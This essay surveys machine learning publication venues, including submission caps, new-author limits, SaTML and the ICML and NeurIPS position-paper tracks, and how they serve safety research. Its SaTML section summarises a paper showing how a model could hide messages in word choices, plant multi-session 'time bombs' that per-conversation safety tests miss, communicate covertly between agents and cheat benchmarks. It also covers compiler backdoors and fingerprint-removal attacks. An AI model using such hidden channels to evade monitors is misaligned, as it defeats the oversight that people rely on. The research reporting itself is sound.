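Database listings give TMLR some standing that doesn't depend on conferences. Scopus approved the journal on 14 January 2025, and the Directory of Open Access Journals approved it a day later. The editors also applied to Web of Science. They recalled that some universities insist on such listings, including some in South America and Europe. For an author at one of those universities, the Scopus listing may matter more than a conference poster.

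### Trying to reduce the volume

ICML first targeted "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the 2026 programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, wrote that these burdened reviewers without necessarily advancing the field. They thought generative AI had made the problem worse.

ICML now treats papers submitted at the same time by the same author as prior work. The author must cite and discuss the other papers in each one and attach anonymous copies. If a group tries one method of detecting deception on three language models and writes a paper about each, these requirements let reviewers see how little each paper adds. Otherwise, three sets of reviewers might each think the method was new.

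ICML may desk-reject every paper by any author of an offending paper, and Agarwal and colleagues warn group leaders that this applies even if they didn't know about the abuse. A student could therefore have an unrelated paper rejected because the supervisor who co-authored it was also an author of an offending paper. The rule is unlikely to hurt careful long-term projects, since researchers working on them would normally discuss their related papers anyway. It may even help them a little by making it harder for faster colleagues to turn one result into three publications. But it sets no maximum number of submissions, and ICML's submissions doubled that year.

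Other organisers have chosen numerical limits.

| Venue | Limit per author | Papers with no qualified author |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | None | Must normally name a qualified reviewer |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers | At most one per author |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 papers | At most one per author |
| ARR from October 2026 | 20 papers per cycle, 5 as first author | Lottery, unless a qualified outsider supports the paper |

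The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a large computer vision conference, keep the existing cap of 25 submissions per author and add ICLR's limit on new authors.

ICLR's programme chairs base the new-author limit on their 2026 data. A fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these, and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The chairs say many of these papers clearly involved poor or AI-generated content, but many others were excellent. They worry that AI lets people produce plausible papers without being able to check the claims, and they cite complaints by the chairs of COLM, a language-model conference, about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability". Theory and interpretability are both important in safety research, so careful newcomers to either field may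 face more suspicion.

The chairs find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit that high because junior researchers in large groups often can't control whether their supervisor joins a paper. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 accepted.

Judging by the 2026 figures, neither limit could have removed many papers. A fifth of submissions had no qualified author, and only about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. That is about 8% of all submissions, and the limit would have removed fewer because each author could keep one. The chairs expected the problem to be much larger in 2027, so the limits may have removed more this time.

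The limits did not stop submissions from growing. Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, about three times the roughly 19,500 implied by ICLR's 2026 acceptance figures. He attached a post in which Denny Zhou says the conference received more papers this time than in all previous years combined. The number might have been even higher without the limits. Hiemstra would prefer conferences to invite their speakers and leave the other papers online. He thinks this would improve the representation of women and of researchers from low-income countries, though that would depend on whom the organisers invited.

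If ICLR accepts the same share of submissions as in 2026, about 44,000 papers will have failed to get in by mid-December. Many will probably go to ICML, whose deadline is five weeks later. These resubmissions will be the first test of the new review policies that ICML's chairs have issued for 2027.

### Who pays for an author's extra papers

A cap can also hurt people who haven't exceeded it. Suppose a professor has 21 submissions, one of which is a student's only paper. If the conference picks that paper at random to reject, the student has no submissions left, while the professor loses less than 5% of theirs. In *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, Cao, Li and colleagues argue that when there are more than three authors, a conference can't always enforce a cap without harming some who kept to it. They think early-career researchers suffer most.

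Random rejection can also remove more papers than necessary. Suppose two professors each have 21 submissions under a limit of 20, and they share one paper. Rejecting the shared paper brings both down to 20, while picking at random from each professor's list would usually remove two papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes an algorithm that uses such overlaps to keep as many papers as possible. In tests on 11 years of ICLR submissions, the algorithm cut unnecessary desk rejections by up to 19%.

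Both objections are weaker against ICLR's procedure than against a simple lottery. ICLR flags excess papers when authors register their abstracts, and rejects papers at random only if an author is still over the limit at the full-paper deadline. The professor therefore has time to protect the student's paper by withdrawing another. But the professor also has more say over which paper is withdrawn, so the student still depends on the professor's goodwill.

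### Who counts as a new author

ICLR's limit on new authors is based on where people have published, regardless of their age or standing in another field. A paper is exempt if at least one author has had a paper accepted at a listed venue. The list includes the three big conferences, JMLR, TMLR and the main conferences in language, vision and robotics. A doctoral student with an experienced supervisor is therefore usually unaffected, while a philosopher who has published on decision theory for thirty years, but never at a listed venue, counts as a new author.

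Safety researchers from outside machine learning are more likely than most to count as new. In late July 2026, ICLR's list of qualifying venues left out COLM, SaTML (a conference on trustworthy machine learning), and FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the social and ethical side of AI. Someone could have published at all four and still count as new, though ICLR invites people to suggest additions. Posts on safety forums don't count either. It is less clear whether a post in ICLR's own blog track would, since the guidelines ask only for an accepted publication at ICLR.

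If six people at a new safety organisation, none with a listed publication, write three papers together, they can submit only one. Working as three separate pairs, they could submit all three, so the limit penalises unpublished researchers for collaborating. The chairs acknowledge that it also disadvantages established interdisciplinary researchers, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly.

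A limit of one paper a year, though, doesn't affect someone who spends three years on one argument. ICLR also exempts new authors from its requirement to supply a reviewer for each submission. At ARR, a new author would have to find a supporter or enter the lottery, which is much harsher on a researcher with a single paper. If the caps leave reviewers with more time for each submission, a newcomer to ICLR who works slowly could even benefit.

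A newcomer who wants to submit more can publish in TMLR first. One accepted paper there lifts the limit for all its authors and for anyone who later writes with them. It is quicker to add a published researcher who did none of the work as a co-author, and the ICLR chairs admit that their rule creates an incentive for such "gift authorship". ARR's system gives less reason to do this, because a supporter doesn't have to be an author. However, the supporter may have to write five reviews, and a researcher with no contacts in the field may find nobody willing.

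The publication lists also affect who can review. A philosopher without the listed publications may be the best available judge of a paper about how rational agents behave, but can't serve as its qualified reviewer at ICLR. Caps on submissions can save existing reviewers some work, but they don't bring in people who know how to assess an argument. ACL Rolling Review has broadened its reviewer criteria and proposes to let people with equivalent experience apply manually, which would help conceptual work more than limiting submissions would.

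## IEEE SaTML, a conference for trustworthy machine learning, since 2023

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in February 2023, is for researchers who study how machine learning systems break, leak data or come under attack. A conference devoted to one subject can recruit reviewers who already know it. The IEEE, an engineering society, publishes the proceedings. SaTML accepts ordinary research, position papers and systematization of knowledge papers, a form from computer security that organises existing work on a subject and draws new conclusions from it.

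### A meeting place for two fields

Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto co-created SaTML and chaired its first programme committee with Patrick McDaniel. Papernot (2022) wrote in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the founders wanted to understand the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems in theory and practice, explore how robust the systems are, and bring together the community trying to make them trustworthy. That community had previously met at workshops and at separate machine learning and security conferences. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* that, after the 2024 meeting, Papernot was pleased that the community now had its own conference.

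The founding call listed attacks on machine learning systems, defences, verification, privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability. It also listed forensic analysis, which investigates why a model produced a particular output or failed. SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the page for the 2026 meeting, has a similar list but no longer includes accountability or transparency. Neither list mentions alignment, though both are open-ended. An alignment researcher could reasonably submit under the nearest topic, "secure and safe machine learning in practice".

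### Research, systematization and position papers

The call for papers for the 2025 meeting, the third IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, allows up to 12 pages of main text for every kind of paper, compared with eight at ICML. Research papers must present new work, evidence or ideas.

A systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper has to offer insights that nobody could get by reading the papers it covers separately, according to *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers*, a guide from the systems research journal JSys. The form comes from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. According to the symposium's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*, security researchers worried that their field was forgetting past work and producing too many incremental results. Some blamed the top conferences, whose emphasis on novelty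 left papers that took stock of a subject without a prominent venue.

One of the SoK papers in SaTML's *Program* for 2026 covers data minimization, the legal principle that organisations should collect only the data they need for a task. Machine learning researchers had worked on parts of this problem without recognising the link to data minimization, and different groups used different terms and measures. Robin Staab, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues built one framework covering the stages at which an organisation can reduce its data and the adversaries it might face. They used it to review existing methods, including ones whose link others had overlooked.

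SaTML also accepts SoK papers that give compelling evidence for or against a long-held belief, which allows criticism of a whole line of research. *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists 17 papers from the first four meetings, some with openly critical titles, such as *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*.

SaTML's rules are loosest for position papers. The founding call asked for views "substantiated by facts or principled arguments", expected most of these papers to be nontechnical, and said the conference would not avoid controversial issues. The 2025 call asks for 5 to 12 "very well-argued" pages on broader issues and visions. Both calls leave more room for conceptual work than TMLR, which requires "empirical or rigorous evidence". ICML also considers whether a position is likely to inspire constructive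 discussion, but neither SaTML call includes this criterion.

However, the 2025 call also lists novelty among the criteria for all submissions. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy tells reviewers to judge SoK papers on their value to the community, not on new results. SaTML's call contains no such exception, so a reviewer could mark down a useful synthesis for containing nothing new.

### Two rounds of review

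SaTML's procedures draw heavily on those of security conferences. Its description of what happens to an accepted paper matches, almost word for word, that of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where Papernot is a programme chair for 2027. A programme committee reviews submissions, and the call doesn't require authors to review in return, whereas ICML does.

Each paper first gets two reviews. If the chairs see no path to acceptance, they reject it about five weeks after the deadline and assign no more reviewers. If they rejected 40% of papers at this point and gave the rest two more reviews each, they would need an average of 3.2 reviews per paper instead of 4. Authors also find out sooner. For the 2026 meeting, SaTML scheduled early rejections for 29 October, three months before ICML's deadline.

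Early rejection is a greater risk for papers that make a contested argument. If a third of the committee disagrees with a paper's premise and the chairs pick reviewers at random, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two reviewers will both disagree with it. The authors could not respond before the decision, because the discussion with reviewers begins three weeks after the early rejections.

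Authors who get through the first round have two weeks to exchange anonymous messages with the reviewers, and they can change the paper in response. SaTML then accepts the paper, rejects it or, in a limited number of cases, invites a major revision. For a major revision, authors get a detailed summary of what the reviewers expect, and the same reviewers judge the new version. The revision period helps if a paper needs a few more weeks, but it is too short for a project that needs another year.

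Authors whose paper another conference rejected must attach the reviews from its latest submission and describe how they dealt with them. This makes it harder to keep resubmitting an unchanged paper in the hope of more favorable reviewers. It also means that an earlier hostile review of a contested argument may influence SaTML's reviewers, although the authors can include a response.

### Threat models

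Security researchers often start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It specifies which attackers a defence is claimed to stop, since few defences would hold against one with unlimited access. ImpNet, an attack presented at SaTML in 2024, uses the compiler that turns a model's code into machine instructions to plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave. A defender whose threat model covered only tampering with the training data would not think to check the compiler.

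Unlike some security conferences, SaTML does not require papers on robustness to involve an attacker. USENIX, which runs one of the largest security conferences, accepts such papers for its 2027 symposium only if they involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system's performance. It excludes work that is mainly about coping with random noise. In 2026, SaTML accepted a paper on recognising images that differ only slightly from the training data, such as photos of an unfamiliar species of bird, a problem that can arise without an attacker.

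Many SaTML authors specify an attacker anyway. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, a 2026 paper, Kai Yao and Marc Juarez tested tools that use subtle patterns, or fingerprints, in an AI-generated image to trace it to the model that made it. They considered attackers who wanted to remove the fingerprint so that nobody could trace the image, or to forge one so that the image would be traced to a different model. They tested each goal twice, giving the attacker either full access to the system under attack (white-box) or limited access from outside (black-box).

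Yao and Juarez tried five attack strategies on 14 fingerprinting methods, using images from eight generators. According to SaTML's programme, removing a fingerprint often succeeded more than 80% of the time with full access and more than 50% with limited access. Forgery was harder, though its success varied a lot depending on which model's fingerprint was forged. The methods that traced images most accurately were often vulnerable to attack. Separate results for removal and forgery are more useful than a single robustness score, because a court deciding whose model made an image would worry most about forgery, while a platform trying to label AI images would worry about removal.

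### A position paper on hidden memory

SaTML also accepted a position paper in 2026 that comes close to a long-term alignment argument. In *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, Ahmed Salem, Andrew Paverd and Sahar Abdelnabi of Microsoft challenge the assumption that a language model carries no information from one session to the next unless someone stores it. They argue that a model can hide information in its output and recover it when that output comes back as input.

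Suppose a model drafts a report with ten places where either of two synonyms would do. Its choices could encode any of 2^10, or 1,024, messages, and the report would still look normal. If the user pasted the report into a new session a week later, the model could read the message and act on it.

As a demonstration, Salem and colleagues built "time bombs", backdoors that activate only after a series of interactions meets hidden conditions. A safety test that examined one conversation at a time could easily miss such a backdoor. Salem and colleagues also discuss how the same mechanism might let AI agents communicate covertly, help models cheat on benchmarks, or make models more aware of their own situation. People can already induce this kind of memory with prompts or extra training. Salem and colleagues are also concerned that it might emerge by itself as developers optimise future models,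 though they consider this more speculative.

The paper had two advantages over *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment. It included a working demonstration, and its central example was a kind of attack that security reviewers would recognise. The other position paper presented that day also included evidence, using interviews to argue that research on federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, neglects the practical obstacles those organisations face. The two acceptances therefore don't show how SaTML's reviewers would treat an argument without new data.

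An author could make an argument about deceptive alignment more familiar to these reviewers by treating the model as the attacker. The paper would specify what the model knows about its monitors and what actions it can take, and reviewers could judge whether a proposed monitor would catch it. But a threat model takes the attacker's motive as given, while *Risks from Learned Optimization* was largely about how training could produce such a motive. Expertise in attacks and defences is of limited help in judging that.

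### Output and audience

SaTML is very small. It published 34 papers in 2024, according to Wyllie, about one for every 77 that ICML accepted. The 2025 proceedings run to 1,026 pages (IEEE, 2025). The first three papers in dblp's *SaTML 2023* average 19 pages, and at that length the 2025 proceedings would hold roughly 50 papers. The 2026 programme lists 21 papers on the first of three days. Its poster numbers go up to 123, but those may be submission numbers. Without submission totals, the acceptance rate is unclear. The waiting times in the table come from the dates in SaTML's calls, and dashes mark missing figures.

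| Meeting | Deadline to decision | Papers | SoK papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raleigh, February 2023 | 75 days | – | 3 |
| Toronto, April 2024 | – | 34 | 4 |
| Copenhagen, April 2025 | 76 days | roughly 50 | 4 |
| Munich, March 2026 | 77 days | – | 6 |

Most of the work is about privacy, fairness, robustness and security. SaTML's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a feed of short posts, describes 23 talks from the last day and a half of the Copenhagen meeting, of which 15 were about privacy or fairness and none was about alignment. Judging by their titles, seven of the 17 SoK papers are mainly about privacy. The one closest to alignment is *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2023 survey of methods for interpreting the inner structures of neural networks.

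Conventional security papers can reach a larger audience elsewhere. The NDSS Symposium, a big security conference, reports that the security of AI and machine learning has become its most popular submission topic. Its organisers suspect that the symposium's promotion to the top tier of Chinese conference rankings substantially increased submissions from China. If they are right, official rankings strongly affect where people send their work, which is a problem for a young conference like SaTML.

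SaTML is missing from ICLR's list of qualifying venues, which suggests that its standing in machine learning is uncertain too. This is only one conference's list, and hiring committees may value SaTML more highly, especially in security departments. Presenting at SaTML also costs money, because at least one author must normally attend, with exceptions for visa problems and other special circumstances. ICML has dropped its attendance requirement.

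For a safety researcher working on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the text an AI agent reads) or backdoors, SaTML's knowledgeable reviewers may make up for its smaller audience. SaTML is a weaker choice for a long-term alignment argument, because most of its reviewers specialise in other topics. It isn't clear whether they have rejected such arguments or hardly anyone has submitted them, but the second seems more likely because the calls for papers have never mentioned alignment.

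## Position papers at ICML since 2024

SaTML invites position papers about security, privacy and trust. ICML, a far larger conference, has accepted them on any part of machine learning since 2024. That year's programme chairs opened a separate track for papers that argue for a view because they thought many of the field's most important discussions were happening outside technical papers (Kolter, Heller and colleagues, *ICML 2024*). Kiri Wagstaff chaired the track, and NeurIPS (2025) named it as the inspiration for a similar track a year later.

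ICML's 2024 main track accepted only original research with "novel results of significant interest". *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) instead required a paper to present a compelling perspective that deserved more exposure among machine learning researchers. Authors still had to support their claims with evidence and reasoning and cite earlier work, but reviewers did not have to agree with the conclusion.

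Reviewers are no longer supposed to mark a paper down only because they reject its premise, which should help papers that divide reviewers, like the one that scored 9, 9 and 2. Reviewers can still call the support weak, though, and people often find the support weak for conclusions they dislike.

Most other rules match the main track's, including the eight-page limit and the yearly deadline. But since 2025, ICML has exempted position papers from the rule that authors must supply a reviewer, so a philosopher or lawyer with no machine learning publications can submit without finding a qualified co-author.

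### Three calls compared

ICML has asked more of position papers each year. The table's 2024 column comes from Wagstaff's announcements, and the 2025 and 2026 columns come from ICML's calls for those years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | No rule mentioned | States the position and starts with "Position:" | Same |
| Opposing views | No section mentioned | A section answering at least one "viable" opposing position | Same, but "credible" |
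| Call to action | One kind of position an author could take | Same | A review criterion for every paper |
| Standard for the position | Compelling | Compelling | Also "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable" |
| Safety in the suggested topics | Concerns of "the AI/AGI safety community" | Regulation, but not safety by name | Same as 2025 |
| Number of review criteria | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The Alternative Views section is probably the most useful addition. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can at least check whether the authors answered a serious objection. ICML requires the section to appear in the main text, not in an appendix, so it takes up some of the eight pages. Authors also choose which opposing views to discuss, and may choose ones that are easy to rebut.

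The call to action is more awkward for conceptual work. By the end of a 2026 position paper, readers should know "what steps should be taken by whom". That suits a policy proposal, but *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, mainly offered new concepts and an account of what could go wrong. It could have included recommendations, but they would not have been its contribution.

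Reviewers seem to apply this criterion loosely. In one of ICML's 2026 position papers, Vacslav Glukhov argues that whether two trained models count as "the same" is a matter of convention, and says explicitly that he isn't proposing to abandon current practice. In another, Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguish three concepts of AI alignment and argue that work promoting one can be counterproductive from the perspective of another. They recommend, among other things, that researchers state which concept a study is about, but most of the paper's value is in the distinction. Conceptual safety work of this sort would have had trouble getting into the main track.

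Removing the safety community from the suggested topics had no obvious effect either. The lists were never meant to be complete, and the track accepted *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025, the first year after the removal.

### What falsifiable could mean here

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. ICML's 2026 call doesn't explain how to apply this test to position papers, which ICML defines as arguing about what should be done.

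*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, another paper from 2025, makes a recommendation that no experiment could refute. Experiments and surveys could test only the factual reasons for it. If one reason is that the goal draws money away from more useful projects, for example, someone could find out where the money went. Whether those projects are more useful is partly a question of values, for which "defendable against credible alternatives" is a better standard than "falsifiable".

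Long-range predictions are hard to review because the evidence may be decades away. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people will lose influence as AI takes over more of society's work. Future events could show that this is wrong, but if it is right, the decisive evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The paper could offer a claim that can be tested sooner. For example, if it claims that governments neglect citizens whose labour they don't need, researchers could look at countries that live on oil revenue.

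Forecasts over a year or two fit the standard much better. In a 2026 paper, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reanalysed data from the evaluation organisation METR on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. They concluded that growth was not exponential and that, on their fitted curve, it had already begun to slow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is strong evidence against their conclusion. Their paper's stated aim was the more modest one of showing that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, which is harder to refute.

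It is more sensible to read the word as requiring an author to say something definite enough for a critic to attack. Reviewers who took it literally would favour a short-term forecast that turns out wrong over a long-term warning that might be right, and there is little sign that they do. The 2026 track also accepted *AI Researchers Must Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, which is about what people ought to do.

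### How many papers get in

ICML accepted 75 position papers in 2024, about 3% of the main-track total. In 2025 it accepted 73, or about 2%, while the main track grew by a quarter. ICML (2026) gives no separate figure for the latest meeting, but the length of the online list suggests there were roughly 220, which would be just over 3% of the main-track total.

ICML does not appear to have published the number of submissions to its position paper track. Before the track's first year, ICML expected acceptance rates similar to the main track's, which would imply about 270 submissions in each of the first two years. The actual rates could have been quite different, so authors choosing between the tracks can't tell which offers a better chance of acceptance.

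### Letting authors rate their reviews

In *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, which won one of the 2025 awards for an outstanding position paper, Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) argue that authors should rate the reviews they get and that conferences should reward good reviewers. They point out that a careless reviewer can keep a paper from being published without facing any consequences.

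Under this proposal, authors would receive each review in two parts. They would first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions, and would rate whether the reviewer had understood the paper and asked constructive questions. They would see the weaknesses and the score only after their rating was final. The area chair would see that rating and the reviewer's average rating across other papers. Authors would also receive a review labelled as AI-written, to help them recognise when a human reviewer had submitted something similar.

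The two stages are meant to stop authors from rating reviews poorly in revenge for low scores. When NeurIPS asked authors in 2022 to evaluate their reviews, they were more likely to find a review helpful if it recommended acceptance. Hiding the score should reduce that bias but won't remove it, because an author who reads one line of praise and six sceptical questions can guess that the score is low.

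For the paper that scored 9, 9 and 2, the authors could have rated how well the third reviewer understood it before they saw the 2. That rating would help the area chair decide how seriously to take the reviewer's objection.

The rewards that Kim and colleagues propose for reviewers are less convincing. They suggest badges for the top 10% and 30% of reviewers, which would appear on their academic profiles. They also suggest a "reviewer impact score" that applies the h-index, a citation measure, to the papers someone has reviewed. A reviewer would score 20 if 20 of those papers had at least 20 citations each. Reviewers could raise this score by choosing papers on fashionable topics, however badly they reviewed them. Slow or unusual work already has trouble finding suitable reviewers, and the score would give them another reason to avoid it.

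Kim and colleagues have good evidence that submissions are growing, such as a 59.8% rise at ICLR in 2025, but weaker evidence that reviews have got worse. They found more reviews without typos and took this as an indirect sign of AI use, while conceding that spelling tools could also explain it. The evidence for badges comes from a study of university students, whose comments became richer when badges were offered, and nobody had tried the full scheme at a conference.

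In their Alternative Views section, they consider three replies:

- Conferences are coping, because the supply of reviewers grows with the field.
- Nobody has shown that reviews are getting worse, and the complaints may come from a vocal minority with rejected papers.
- Fewer people will agree to review if authors can rate them.

They answer the first objection by saying that more reviewers doesn't guarantee enough qualified ones, and ICML's shortage of reviewers in 2026 supports them. To the second, they reply that nobody has shown quality is holding up either, and they ask for a large survey. That is fair, but it concedes that a decline is unproven, which is odd for a paper with "crisis" in its title. Huang's later simulation of ICLR decisions found no robust trend in their consistency, which also fits the sceptics' view, though reviewers can be consistent and still shallow. They hope the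 rewards will attract enough reviewers to make up for any the ratings deter.

A more serious problem is that reviewers could earn good ratings by being nice. Kim acknowledged this in an AIhub interview, *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025), and said the team was still looking for a solution. The paper recommends starting with a pilot in a small track or workshop, and ICML's own position track would have been about the right size.

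Conferences have so far been more willing to punish bad reviewers. CVPR rejected 19 papers in 2025 because their authors had been highly irresponsible as reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues warned that ICML 2026 might reject every paper by a reviewer who failed in their duties. Neither rule depends on authors' ratings.

### Alignment methods as tools for censors

The 2026 award went to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, in which Ball and Hackemann (2026) criticise alignment research from within the field. They argue that methods for making AI follow human values work just as well for someone with bad values. A company that can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can also train it to withhold the history of a massacre.

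They count a use of these methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The second condition is very broad and could cover a company that trains its chatbot to avoid criticising the company's products.

The paper's main contribution is to examine what a censor would need at each stage where a developer shapes a model. Most of its cases come from news reports.

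| Stage | What a censor needs | How deep the change goes | Reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Control of the whole training process and very high computing power | Fundamental, since the model never learns the material | Chinese companies remove text using lists of problematic keywords |
| Further training on preferences or written rules | The model's weights and moderate to high computing power | Persistent, though more training can undo it | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 test prompts that a model must refuse |
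| Controls while the model runs | Access to the running system and usually little computing power | Superficial | The politics of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok shifted, apparently after changes to its hidden instructions |

About half of the Chinese refusal prompts reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Such control can also be clumsy, as when some changes to Grok, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", led the chatbot to praise Hitler.

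These cases are good evidence that governments and companies already use such methods to control information, but weaker evidence that alignment researchers are making the problem worse. Keyword lists are much older than language models, and anyone who runs a chatbot can edit its instructions. To support the claim in their title, Ball and Hackemann would need to show that alignment research helped censors do something they could not easily have done without it. The best candidate is training on human preferences, and another is more accurate classifiers for blocking unwanted output, but Ball and Hackemann don't try to measure how much either has helped.

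One of the examples supports the opposite conclusion. Western models also give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese. This happens because the available training text has already been through Chinese censorship, and it did not require an alignment method.

The paper responds to opponents on both sides. Some people might want alignment research to stop because they think adults should decide for themselves what to read. They might see jailbreaks as a way to protect that freedom, much as VPNs let people get around national internet controls. Ball and Hackemann reply that chatbots without safeguards have already contributed to suicides and could help criminals and terrorists, and that alignment will become critical as AI acts with less supervision.

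Critics might call the danger exaggerated, since a government can ban foreign models and democracies have courts and laws to prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann answer that laws only help where a state is willing and able to enforce them, and that the US Constitution may even protect private companies that manipulate their models. They don't answer the point about bans. One possible answer is that everyone can see a ban, while people who use a permitted model may never learn what it leaves out.

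The paper proposes tests that can detect censorship without the developer's cooperation, more competition between developers, and public education. It also calls for researchers to write honestly about how others could misuse their work. The paper won ICML's award, and it criticises ICML for letting main-track authors paste in a standard sentence instead of writing a real impact statement.

### Isolation and provocation

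A separate track might make arguments easier to ignore. At ICML 2025, *Oral 1B Positions* was an hour of talks only on position papers, moderated by Wagstaff, and anyone who came for technical results could go elsewhere. But Kolter and colleagues opened the track because they thought these discussions were already taking place outside technical papers. If so, most of the arguments would probably have stayed on blogs and social media without it.

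Position papers were also more likely than main-track papers to be presented as talks at ICML 2025. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists 12 of the 73 position papers as talks, or 16%. The conference had 120 talks and 3,260 main-track papers, so fewer than 4% of main-track papers can have been talks.

Some position papers also include experiments. In a 2026 paper, Nikita Marshalkin tested 14 models on three face-recognition benchmarks to support the claim that age-estimation software doesn't process biometric data, a distinction that matters under several privacy laws. A main-track reviewer might have found the measurements modest, but in the position track they served as evidence for a legal argument.

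Conventional papers can also get in through the position paper track. ICML says a paper arguing that everyone should use the author's new algorithm belongs in the main track. Yet one 2026 position paper, *Profiling Game Worlds by Transition Complexity*, proposes a set of metrics and calls for other researchers to report them. Neither its title nor that of *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, a largely experimental study of image recognition, states a position. Space in the track is limited, so papers like these may take places from authors with no other route into ICML.

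The criteria could also reward provocation. ICML asked reviewers in 2025 whether a paper's topic was likely to inspire discussion, and in 2026 whether its position was. The change gives authors more reason to take a startling position. They must also state their position in the title, and the position must not be obvious.

ICML's chairs ask for "constructive, civil" discussion and discourage papers that "promote unsupported opinion". In Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues' *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (2026), the position-paper track's chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, say they looked for important but neglected issues, clear evidence, careful treatment of other views and practical recommendations. Each read all the nominated papers independently, and their rankings were nearly identical. That is reassuring, but they were only two people, while the main-track awards had a committee of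 11.

Ball and Hackemann's paper fits that description reasonably well. Its title is an accusation, but the text explicitly states that alignment research should continue. Combining a bold title with a qualified text is harder when the argument is more tentative, such as that training could produce a deceptive model. If the title uses "could", reviewers may find the position too weak to discuss, and if it uses "will", it claims more than the paper can support.

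## Position papers at NeurIPS and AI-written arguments, 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS opened a position-paper track in 2025, a year after ICML, and accepted only 40 papers. In 2026 the track received almost 1,000 submissions, and its chairs rejected 178 of them before review, largely because a commercial AI detector had flagged most of their text. By then arXiv had stopped accepting unreviewed position papers in computer science. A reviewer may still need hours to check a plausible argument that AI can now write in minutes.

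### The 2025 pilot

*NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025) invited researchers to argue about what the machine learning field was getting right and wrong, which open problems deserved more attention, and how governments, armies and doctors might use its methods for good or ill. Accepted papers would appear in the conference proceedings.

The position paper track received 657 submissions, and the chairs desk-rejected 140 of them (21%). According to NeurIPS, people screened every paper without using AI and looked at each rejected paper a second time. They rejected papers that were badly formatted, had an argument that was hard to follow, or had a title that didn't express the argument. They also rejected many "semi-technical" papers, which argued that everyone should adopt the authors' own method and cited benchmark results as evidence.

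The chairs accepted 40 of the 496 papers that remained after withdrawals, or about 8%, compared with 24.5% in that year's main track. According to NeurIPS (2025), they kept the number low so that they could give each accepted paper more attention, with new presentation formats and help in communicating its argument, and so that it could start a public discussion. They also passed over some excellent papers that were too technical or needed specialised knowledge that might limit the audience.

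Wanting to promote each paper is a good reason to limit talks but a weaker reason to limit places in the proceedings. The concern about specialised subjects would also count against much conceptual safety research, since readers must learn several new terms before they can follow an argument about deceptive alignment. The chairs defended their decision for the pilot year but recommended that future tracks have the resources to accept a larger share.

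Around 35% of the reviewers were unresponsive, according to NeurIPS (2026). If each paper had three reviewers, and reviewers failed to respond independently at that rate, only 27% of papers would have received all three reviews. Assigning five reviewers to each paper would have raised the share with at least three reviews to 76%. The chairs had to find many emergency reviewers and missed their own deadline for decisions. Before the results came out, they emailed authors to suggest preparing to resubmit elsewhere, but some authors still missed other conferences' deadlines.

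Authors also couldn't debate their reviewers. The chairs replaced the usual author replies with a survey, in which authors could explain how they would change the paper, and a separate process for reporting misconduct. The chairs cited research suggesting that replies can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. Area chairs read the survey answers, but an author couldn't try to persuade a reviewer who had rejected the paper's premise.

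### What the pilot attracted

*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 papers with public reviews, half of them from NeurIPS. An AI model classified the papers by their main claim. It labelled about 70% of the NeurIPS papers as proposing a change to an existing practice, such as the use of a flawed benchmark, and 23% as proposing a new direction for the field. A person who labelled the papers without seeing the model's labels agreed with 81% of those labels.

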